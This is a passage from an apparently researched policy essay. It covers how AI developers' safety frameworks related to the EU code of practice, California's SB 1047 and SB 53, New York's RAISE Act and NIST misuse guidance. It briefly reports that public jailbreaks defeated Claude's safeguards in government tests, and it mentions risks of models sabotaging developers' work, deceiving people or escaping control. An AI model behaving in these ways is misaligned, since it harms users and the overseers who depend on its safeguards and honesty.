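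The code only partly addresses Campos's objection. A company has to state and justify its acceptance criteria, but it still chooses them. Two developers could set quite different limits on the risk of a biological attack and both follow the code, unless the AI Office rejects one of the justifications. On this point, the code's main advantage over a voluntary framework is that someone outside the company can ask for a better justification.

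Outside evaluation and incident reporting were also largely new. Independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. A company must report the theft of model weights within five days of learning about it, and an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure within two days. No company's first framework contained deadlines like these.

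Some of the companies' promises became weaker in the code or disappeared from it. The code sets no fixed testing interval, such as every fourfold increase in compute, and has no common description of a level 3 model. It allows companies to proceed with development only if the risk is acceptable, but Anthropic's original promise to pause was easier for outsiders to check because it was tied to specific security measures. Outsiders also see less of the paperwork than the AI Office does, since signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

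### Who signed

More than twenty companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after fighting the Spanish proposal. Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, worried that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, citing copyright, approval times and trade secrets.

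xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to far more developers than the safety chapter does, so one should not read every objection to the code as an objection to safety frameworks.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had published its own safety framework in February 2025, so it was willing to have a framework but not to accept this version under a regulator's oversight. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that valued the freedom to change its own rules. But Meta objected to all three chapters, and it releases many models openly, which makes duties such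 as recalling a model or monitoring its use harder to meet. Its refusal would be stronger evidence that it wanted this freedom if it had rejected only the safety chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Dawn reported that European and some American technology companies had pressed for a delay and that the Commission had resisted. The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

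Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The effect on the frameworks will depend on how the AI Office answers questions about each model, such as whether the company's acceptance criteria are strict enough. Signatories face pressure beyond fines, because a company that weakens its framework now has to send the new version to a regulator that can ask why. In 2023 it needed only the approval of its own leaders or board.

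### Which way the influence ran

The wording of the Act had little influence on the first frameworks. Anthropic mentioned EU policy proposals only in a general list of influences, and Google DeepMind cited the British government's guide. OpenAI published ten days after the December deal, when its details were still unclear, which was too soon for the deal to have shaped much of the document. Google DeepMind published five months later and had more time, but it still left out the risks to rights and democracy that made the EU's approach distinctive.

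The prospect of some European law may still have made executives more willing to approve a framework, but the White House commitments and the Bletchley summit also put pressure on them to do so.

The companies' influence on the EU is easier to see, but it came late. Article 55 grew out of Parliament's text and the EU's platform laws, and the code borrowed the frameworks' structure a year and a half later. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the code, it said its framework under the code would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The frameworks thus served as prototypes for the code, and the drafters changed them roughly as METR had hoped, by asking for more than the companies had volunteered.

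By 2025 the EU code could influence company frameworks as well as draw on them, and manipulation is a useful test of whether it did. The code's third draft, published in March 2025, listed harmful manipulation as a risk. The following month, OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, from the main categories of its framework. Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September, about two months after the final code appeared.

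Google's change is consistent with the code having shaped the revisions, but its researchers had been studying persuasion for years, and it might have made the change anyway. OpenAI's change is more informative because it went against the draft code. It suggests that even a company about to sign the code did not treat its public framework as the place to meet European requirements. As a signatory, OpenAI still has to assess manipulation, but it can do so in the documents it sends to the AI Office.

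## What developers did when California proposed to make their frameworks binding

Under EU law, writing a framework is one way for a developer to meet its duties. California proposed to require a framework before any of the big developers had published one. Senator Scott Wiener unveiled SB 294 on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic's policy took effect.

SB 294 was only an outline, but it described something close to a responsible scaling policy. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, developers of the most advanced models would have had to disclose which risks they were testing for, how they planned to improve the tests, what they would do about warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits where needed. About two weeks later, METR published a similar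 list of what a good policy should contain.

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had advised on both documents, said in the press release that by requiring such policies, California could hold labs accountable "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". His support for making the policies compulsory came before critics had attacked them as a substitute for law, which is good evidence for the prototype view.

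The bill also contained provisions that no company put in its framework, such as identity checks on large customers of cloud companies and strong liability for foreseeable damage.

### What SB 1047 required

Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California, so safety advocates were again closely involved. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, described the bill's duties as basic precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices".

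The early text went well beyond those practices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March 2024 version would have required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities, and to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. The developer would have had no model to test at that point. If it could not rule out those abilities, it would have had to adopt a list of safeguards, including a written safety and security protocol, and follow guidance from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

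The version that the California Legislature passed in August had no such certificate. Instead, every developer of a covered model needed a protocol before it started training. The protocol had to:

- set out protections that would amount to reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them;
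- describe tests of the model and of copies that other people might modify;
- describe the conditions under which the company would shut the model down;
- explain how the company could change the protocol.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

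The remaining duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish the protocol with any justified redactions.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
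3. Within 30 days of release, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.
4. Every year, the developer had to review its protocol. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
5. If a safety incident occurred, such as somebody stealing the model's weights, the developer had 72 hours after learning of it to tell the attorney general.

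A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded, although opponents often claimed it did. The newsletter writer thezvi calls this exclusion a special exemption for open models in *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the bill.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. No single factor would have settled the question, but the companies' own documents would have helped define the legal standard for the whole industry. A developer that improved its protocol would have made its competitors' look worse in court, and the comparison would have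 become easier for every developer if most had weakened theirs together.

### SB 1047 beside Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy is the most natural comparison, since it was the oldest framework and the most specific about safeguards.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed | Anthropic's policy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When safeguards are due | A protocol and basic protections before training any covered model | Level 3 security before training a level 3 model; level 3 deployment safeguards before anyone uses it |
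| What counts as a catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in two of the categories | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Changes that others make to the model | The protocol must explain how tests allow for them | A model counts as level 3 if work costing under 1% of its training would make it one |
| When to stop | The company describes its own conditions for a shutdown | Training pauses if a test triggers before security is ready |
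| Amending the document | By the company's own procedure, with the new version published within 30 days | With the board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Responsible staff | Senior personnel | An officer who reports to the trust |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | Expert attempts to defeat the level 3 safeguards |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | No comparable deadline |
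| Who can object | The attorney general, in court | The board and the trust |

Senator Scott Wiener was largely right that the bill covered what the leading companies already claimed to do. His office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* quotes him as saying that it "codifies commitments" the largest companies had made voluntarily, and most rows in the upper half of the table support him. In one respect the bill was more lenient than Anthropic's commitment, because it let the company choose when to shut a model down, whereas Anthropic had tied its pause to a particular event.

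The bill added most in the lower half of the table. No developer had promised to let a state official take it to court, to report incidents within three days, or to publish a yearly audit. The bill's threshold for damage was also hundreds of times lower than Anthropic's. A developer could therefore be sincere about its framework and still object to SB 1047, but it could not fairly claim that writing a protocol was an unfamiliar burden.

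### What a violation could have cost

The bill tied civil penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. The limit was 10% for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a model with $100 million of training compute, about the smallest that the bill covered, this works out as follows:

- first violation: up to 10% × $100 million = $10 million;
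- second violation: up to 30% × $100 million = $30 million;
- three violations together: up to $10 million + $30 million + $30 million = $70 million.

For a model that cost $1 billion, each figure would be ten times as large. The March version had based the percentages on all development costs except labour. If data and other expenses had added $20 million to the smaller model's cost, the limits would have been $12 million and $36 million.

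These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that published a thin protocol without causing any such harm or threat would not have paid them, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

After a catastrophe, the fine would have been a small part of the cost to the developer. A $10 million fine is 2% of $500 million in harm, but the attorney general could also have sought compensatory and punitive damages. According to thezvi, a developer that negligently caused such a disaster could expect to lose a huge lawsuit under existing law, and SB 1047 mainly added transparency. If that is right, the companies that opposed the bill over liability were partly objecting to a risk they already faced.

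### Anthropic's "support if amended" letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes.

Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers should have a protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It compared these protocols to its own framework and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Magic. By then it had applied its policy to two major product launches, and it considered such a policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill.

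Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue over an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. The version of the bill then before the committee required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew which practices worked, and that the first product launch under its own policy had exposed many ambiguities. It argued that if state officials guessed wrong about safety measures, companies would have to follow bad rules.

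It proposed a different arrangement:

1. Companies that develop models costing more than $100 million must publish a protocol, but the state does not decide what is in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state mainly enforces honesty. It checks that the company has published a protocol and is not lying about following it.
3. If a catastrophe occurs and a poor protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

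Anthropic called this deterrence and described the third step as the heart of the proposal. The proposal is hard to explain as a simple wish to avoid regulation, because a company with that motive would not usually volunteer for clearer liability. But deterrence costs a developer little until a disaster happens, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Liability is therefore least effective at deterring the worst disasters, which are the reason for having such a law.

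The letter was also a retreat from Anthropic's position a year earlier, when its proposal to NTIA and Amodei's Senate testimony had both called for enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic's explanation was that a year of using its policy had shown how immature the methods were, which is the kind of lesson a prototype is meant to provide. A less flattering explanation, also consistent with the letter, is that strict rules appealed to Anthropic less in a bill that might pass within weeks than they had in a Senate hearing.

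### The August amendments

In mid-August the committee passed a much-changed bill. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, who worked for one of the sponsors, attributed the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. thezvi lists them, and many follow Anthropic's letter:

- "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a more relaxed standard;
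- civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat;
- the Frontier Model Division disappeared, and so did the penalties for perjury;
- a company would be responsible for a model it had fine-tuned only if it spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning;
- developers had to publish their protocols, where the March version had only made them give a copy to the state.

The last of these made the bill stronger, and Anthropic had asked for it too. Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had dealt with the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

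In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. Some of the division's powers had moved to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for the auditors who would judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. He feared the state might bring back detailed rules this way. The attorney general could also still seek court orders before any harm occurred. The bill also kept the 72-hour deadline, the checks on cloud customers and broad protection for whistleblowers. He thought a company like his could manage these burdens if the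 state was sensible about them.

His case for the bill was unusually frank about the weaknesses of voluntary frameworks. He said that some companies still had none and that others had been vague about theirs. Companies could mislead the public about their protocols or test results, and neither the public nor lawmakers could check. He also warned that compulsory transparency might not be enough, because a company could announce very weak practices and face only disapproval. A developer that wanted its framework to prevent a law would be unlikely to tell a governor this while a bill was on its way to him. However, Anthropic already had a detailed framework, so much of the extra cost of complying would have fallen on its competitors.

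### Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. He said that weapons risks were a matter of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise, and that if states competed for the few available specialists, everyone would have fewer. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

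Kwon objected to who would enforce the rules and barely discussed the protocol itself. He did not argue that it would be too expensive or unworkable, or offer OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a substitute. An objection to state law is more convincing when a federal alternative is available, but Kwon did not mention any federal bill that would make a developer write a protocol or follow it. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. By his description, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third was about education. He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, as though the order were a voluntary commitment, but OpenAI had signed the earlier White House commitments.

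According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the suggestion that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. Fortune also reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill and that Representative Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. OpenAI therefore had prominent Democratic allies, some of whom it quoted in its letter.

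Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Google's case is closer to OpenAI's, because it had published a framework in May. Meta had promised at Seoul to write one but did not publish it until after the veto, so in August 2024 it had no framework for the bill to make binding. Meta also had a more specific concern, because it releases many of its models openly and the bill would have held the original developer responsible for copies that others had modified cheaply. Meta's opposition is therefore weaker evidence about whether companies minded having their own frameworks enforced.

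### Supporting the content while opposing enforcement

SB 1047 is the best evidence in this history of how developers felt about turning their frameworks into law, because it was a written bill with a real chance of passing. Almost no developer with a framework attacked the idea of having one. Anthropic praised the idea, and OpenAI did not object to it. The developers disagreed with the bill about who would judge the framework, when, and with what powers.

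The pre-emption view predicts this pattern and explains OpenAI's behavior quite well. OpenAI had favored federal rules before, but in 2024 leaving regulation to the federal government would have kept the company's framework voluntary for the foreseeable future.

The same view explains Anthropic's conduct less well, because Anthropic helped to rewrite the bill and then told the governor that it was probably worth having. The prototype view doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position either, because it predicts that a company will want its tested procedures made binding, and Anthropic argued that its procedures were still too rough for the state to enforce. Amodei thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, between August 2026 and August 2027.

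It is harder to say whether the bill changed the frameworks themselves. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the debate had forced major labs "to get specific" about protections. Anthropic's letters were specific about the law it would accept, which is different from making more specific promises about its models. OpenAI's letter contained no new promises. The bill may still have influenced Anthropic's second policy, but the letters contain no direct evidence of that.

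### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The Assembly approved the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate approved it by 29 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in his veto message. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. It ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic functions. And it was not based on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

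However, he rejected the arguments that would have helped the companies most. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

Newsom's veto message also did not mention the companies' frameworks, so it gives no evidence that these voluntary commitments forestalled the law. If they had persuaded him that a law was unnecessary, the message was the obvious place to say so, and that would have been a more comfortable reason to give than a technical dispute about thresholds. The frameworks may still have influenced him or his staff, since a veto message need not list everything a governor considered.

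The threshold was probably not decisive either. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that exempts still more companies. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model matters less. But Newsom's warning about small, dangerous models applies to SB 53 just as much.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 partly on its recommendations, and Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain its contents favourably. (Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report.)

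The protocol survived as the "frontier AI framework". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write one, describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from models that only their own staff use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill sets no specific standards for any of these. A company must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and then do what it has written. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

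SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic requested in July 2024 than SB 1047 ever was.

| | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is in the document | The company | The company, within a duty of reasonable care | The company, on ten required subjects |
| Penalties before any harm | Mainly for not publishing or following the protocol, or for lying about it | Only for an imminent threat, though courts could order compliance | For breaches of the duties to publish, report, be honest and follow the framework |
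| New regulator | None | A nine-member board | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life or safety is in imminent danger |
| Checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Remove | Kept in a narrower form | Removed |
| Liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Add | The protocol's quality counts in court | No new liability |

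The main exception is the liability in the last row, which SB 53 drops. Anthropic had called it the core of its proposal, and in August 2024 Amodei had listed strong incentives among three essential elements of any such law. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the absence of new liability as one of the bill's features. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, accepting a law without something it had considered essential a year before. The legislature kept the parts of Anthropic's proposal that burdened developers least.

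SB 53 became weaker in the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation fell from about 10% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

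SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047 overall, but it enforces a company's own promises more directly. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of compute, and up to $100 million for one trained with $1 billion. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million whatever the model cost. Under SB 1047, a developer that ignored its protocol without endangering anyone would have faced a court order at most, while SB 53 lets the state fine it without waiting for harm.

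Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the committee listed as a supporter. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. OpenAI (2025) changed its approach from the year before and asked California, in an August letter, to avoid duplicating the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, which already contained many similar requirements. Because a binding regime existed elsewhere by then, OpenAI could ask for consistency without arguing that states should stay out altogether.

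### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed SB 53, but in October 2025 the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, and parts of the AI industry were lobbying hard against it. Singer and Phillips-Robins described it as a similar set of rules focused on transparency, and noted that the version before Hochul required developers to report less serious incidents than SB 53 does. They expected California's law to help the bill's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match it. The act has since become law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

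Once California required large developers to publish a framework, a similar rule elsewhere added little to their obligations, so it was harder for them to oppose. But California's law also set a modest standard for other states to copy.

The legislators do not seem to think publication is enough. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws wanted leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification. Three years after he wrote SB 294, Wiener was asking companies for another voluntary commitment, this time on something his law had not required.

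### Anthropic's second framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of the law and other regulations. It wrote this new document instead of simply submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

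The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work or escape control. It sets out tiers of capability, the safeguards for them, and procedures for protecting model weights and handling incidents. Anthropic says much of this evolved from practices it had followed for years.

The law may have changed the content of Anthropic's framework a little. The 2023 policy had no separate trigger for cyberattacks at level 3, whereas SB 53 counts some cyberattacks as catastrophic risks and the EU's code requires companies to assess them. But models had become much better at hacking by the end of 2025, so Anthropic had good reason to cover cyberattacks anyway.

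The change in form is clearer. Before 2026, one document had to serve as a research plan, an internal rule and a public promise. Once California can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company takes a risk by including ambitious targets it may miss, such as protecting model weights from a hostile government. With two documents, Anthropic can keep such targets in the voluntary one and put only what it is confident of doing in the binding one.

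That may well be better than a single cautious document. It also means that SB 53's duty to follow the framework and justify changes to it presumably does not cover promises made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would still have some legal exposure for those promises, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But openly lowering a voluntary target is not a false statement about it.

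## What the US AI Safety Institute's guidance and testing agreements added

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had no legal power over developers. In July 2024 it published draft advice on managing dangerous models, and a month later it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models. If government advice could shape the frameworks without the force of law, later versions should show signs of it.

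### What the institute recommended

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a U.S. AI Safety Institute draft also known as NIST AI 800-1, covers only deliberate misuse. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for such guidelines, and NIST presented the draft as voluntary best practices.

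The draft has seven objectives and 21 practices. For each practice, the institute listed records that a company could show to the public or to selected outsiders. A company could use other methods if it documented them and explained why they worked at least as well.

| Objective | Main practices | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | List who might misuse the model and how; assess the impact; predict the model's abilities before building it | The list, the impact assessments, and the predictions beside later test results |
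| Plan | Decide how much risk is unacceptable; make a roadmap for safeguards | The risk thresholds and the roadmap |
| Prevent theft | Assess the risk of theft; compare it with the company's limit before development; maintain security | Results of security tests and a summary of protections |
| Measure risk | Test capabilities; have red teams attack the safeguards | Methods in enough detail to repeat the tests; the red team's goal, skills, time and results |
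| Manage risk before release | Assess each planned release; add proportionate safeguards; release only if the risk is under control | The level of access, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision |
| Respond after release | Monitor misuse; handle incidents; protect staff who report problems and outside researchers; pay bounties for flaws | Summaries of the monitoring, the procedures and the protections |
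| Be transparent | Publish regular reports; disclose practices to independent outsiders; report incidents | Who receives what, and how the company reports incidents |

Suppose a company plans a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Under the draft, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Before training, it describes a "threat profile": who the attacker is, what the attacker wants to do, and which of the model's abilities would help. It estimates how much the model would add to the tools that person already has.
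2. It predicts the new model's abilities from similar existing models, and sets a limit on the risk it will accept from this threat.
3. It combines the predicted abilities with the chance of theft. If the risk is above its limit, it adjusts or halts development until the risk is under control.
4. It tests the model, starting with cheap tests if they are suitable. If these are worrying or inconclusive, it moves to more expensive ones. An independent red team then tries to get past the safeguards, and the company allows for any advantage a real attacker would have in time or expertise.
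5. It releases the model only if the remaining risk is within the limit, preferably with some margin, and then watches for misuse.

The institute admitted that the science behind some of these steps was weak. It was often unclear how a model's measured abilities related to real harm, and there were few good ways to judge safeguards under realistic conditions. Companies would therefore have had to set limits on risks that were hard to measure.

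### Comments and the second draft

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, sent its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) on 9 September. SIIA wanted the institute to acknowledge how hard misuse risks are to measure, and to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. That label might have mattered legally because SB 1047, then awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance.

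The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a different concern in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), submitted the same day. It welcomed the draft but wanted later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented on the first. The new version gave more advice to developers of open models and other companies in the supply chain, and put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its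 recommendations. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the draft a "marked improvement" (CDT 2025).

NIST's summary omits some important changes between the first draft and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set and record a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected capabilities and explain why they are adequate |
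| Release | Only where misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling it | Consider changing or delaying it if the risk cannot be adequately managed |
| Security before development | A separate practice | One recommendation within an objective marked "if necessary" |
| Last resort | Not developing the model at all | Delaying development |
| Red teams | Independent outside experts | Independence is one factor in choosing the team |
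| Disclosure of practices | To independent people able to hold the company to account | To other developers, deployers and others, to advance AI safety science |

Most of these changes gave developers more freedom. The first is the most interesting because Siméon Campos had criticised the company policies in 2023 for not specifying how much risk was acceptable. The July draft would have had companies specify this. In January the institute replaced this with a practice much closer to the companies' own if-then commitments, though a company's tolerance for risk remained something to consider. Industry comments may have prompted the change, as may the difficulty of measuring risk, which the institute had acknowledged from the start.

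The second draft is more demanding about testing methods. Its appendix on chemical and biological weapons covers "uplift studies", which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. It says that a study should be large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and that laboratory participants should get several attempts because people often improve markedly after their first failures. It also says that researchers should examine the most successful participants closely, since a model might make a few people dangerous without raising the average much.

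Smaller developers could rely partly on other companies' studies. A laboratory study might show how much one model helps with making viruses. If a new model does much worse than that one on questions about laboratory problems, its developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. This saves money, but it works only if the questions measure the abilities that mattered in the laboratory.

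NIST seems never to have finalised the guidance. President Trump revoked the underlying order five days after the second draft came out, but the institute had also based the guidance on an act of Congress, and it kept the comment period open until 15 March. The latest evidence of the draft's status is a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), which describes the draft as still active in August 2025 and mentions no final version.

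### Did the guidance change the frameworks?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute learned from the companies, as its citations show. Its advice on listing threats cited the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Its advice on monitoring misuse cited safety policies from six companies, most of which had published them for the Bletchley summit. The second draft cited Anthropic's October 2024 policy when it suggested forecasting how better tools might improve a model after release.

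Many of the recommendations were also older than the guidance. Anthropic's first policy already included a conditional pause, a safety margin and expert red-teaming, and OpenAI's framework included forecasts of dangerous capabilities. When such measures appear in later frameworks, they could easily have come from these two documents rather than from the guidance.

Recommendations that were new in July 2024 are a better test of the guidance's influence. The clearest example is the recommendation to set a threshold for each threat, which developers do not seem to have adopted. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues still found every company weak on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks also continued to leave out non-consensual sexual images, which the institute had included from the start.

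The frameworks also kept subjects that the guidance left out. All three early developers had thresholds for models that act autonomously, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 version added an approach to models that might deceive people and undermine their control. This addition suggests that Google DeepMind did not take its framework's scope from the institute.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, is a closer match. Meta works through threat scenarios and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out, which resembles the institute's use of threat profiles and marginal risk. But Meta releases many models openly, so it has its own reason to prefer a test that discounts what people can already do. Meta also had less than four weeks between the second draft and the Paris summit, so any influence probably came from the first draft.

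Anthropic had about eleven weeks between the first draft of the guidance and its own October 2024 policy. That was enough time to borrow a detail or two, but probably not to redesign a policy it had been revising for months. The guidance seems to have had little effect on what the frameworks promised. It may have been more useful to the staff who ran the tests, whose choices would not necessarily appear in a framework.

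### The August 2024 agreements

The institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute, working with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate and reduce risks.

The agreements let government staff run tests themselves, and they might find something a company had missed. Under the 2023 reporting duties, the government had relied on companies' descriptions of their own tests.

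However, the institute could not block or delay a release, whatever it found. The parties did not publish the text of the agreements, so outsiders could not see how much time testers would get, which versions of a model they would receive, or what they could publish. Access "before release" could mean months or a few days, and a short test is much less likely to uncover a dangerous ability.

### What the joint tests found

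The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports in November and December 2024. They compared each model with earlier ones on tasks in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

OpenAI's o1 solved some cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could. The American testers also tried public jailbreaks on Claude, and these got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic's policy did not require stronger protection, because the company still rated its models at level 2.

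The U.S. AI Safety Institute reported that in the biology tests, models did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when they could write and run code and use biological software. A company that tested its model without such tools could therefore conclude that the model was below a capability threshold, even though a user who had them could bring it above.

The institute also cited both reports, along with OpenAI's own, as evidence that the best models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than real misuse. Passing such tests shows little about how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests.

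The two institutes called their findings preliminary and did not say whether either model was safe to release. They had limited time, and users often discover better ways to use a model after its release. The results were still useful evidence for a developer applying its own framework, but the developer decided how to act on them.

### From safety institute to CAISI
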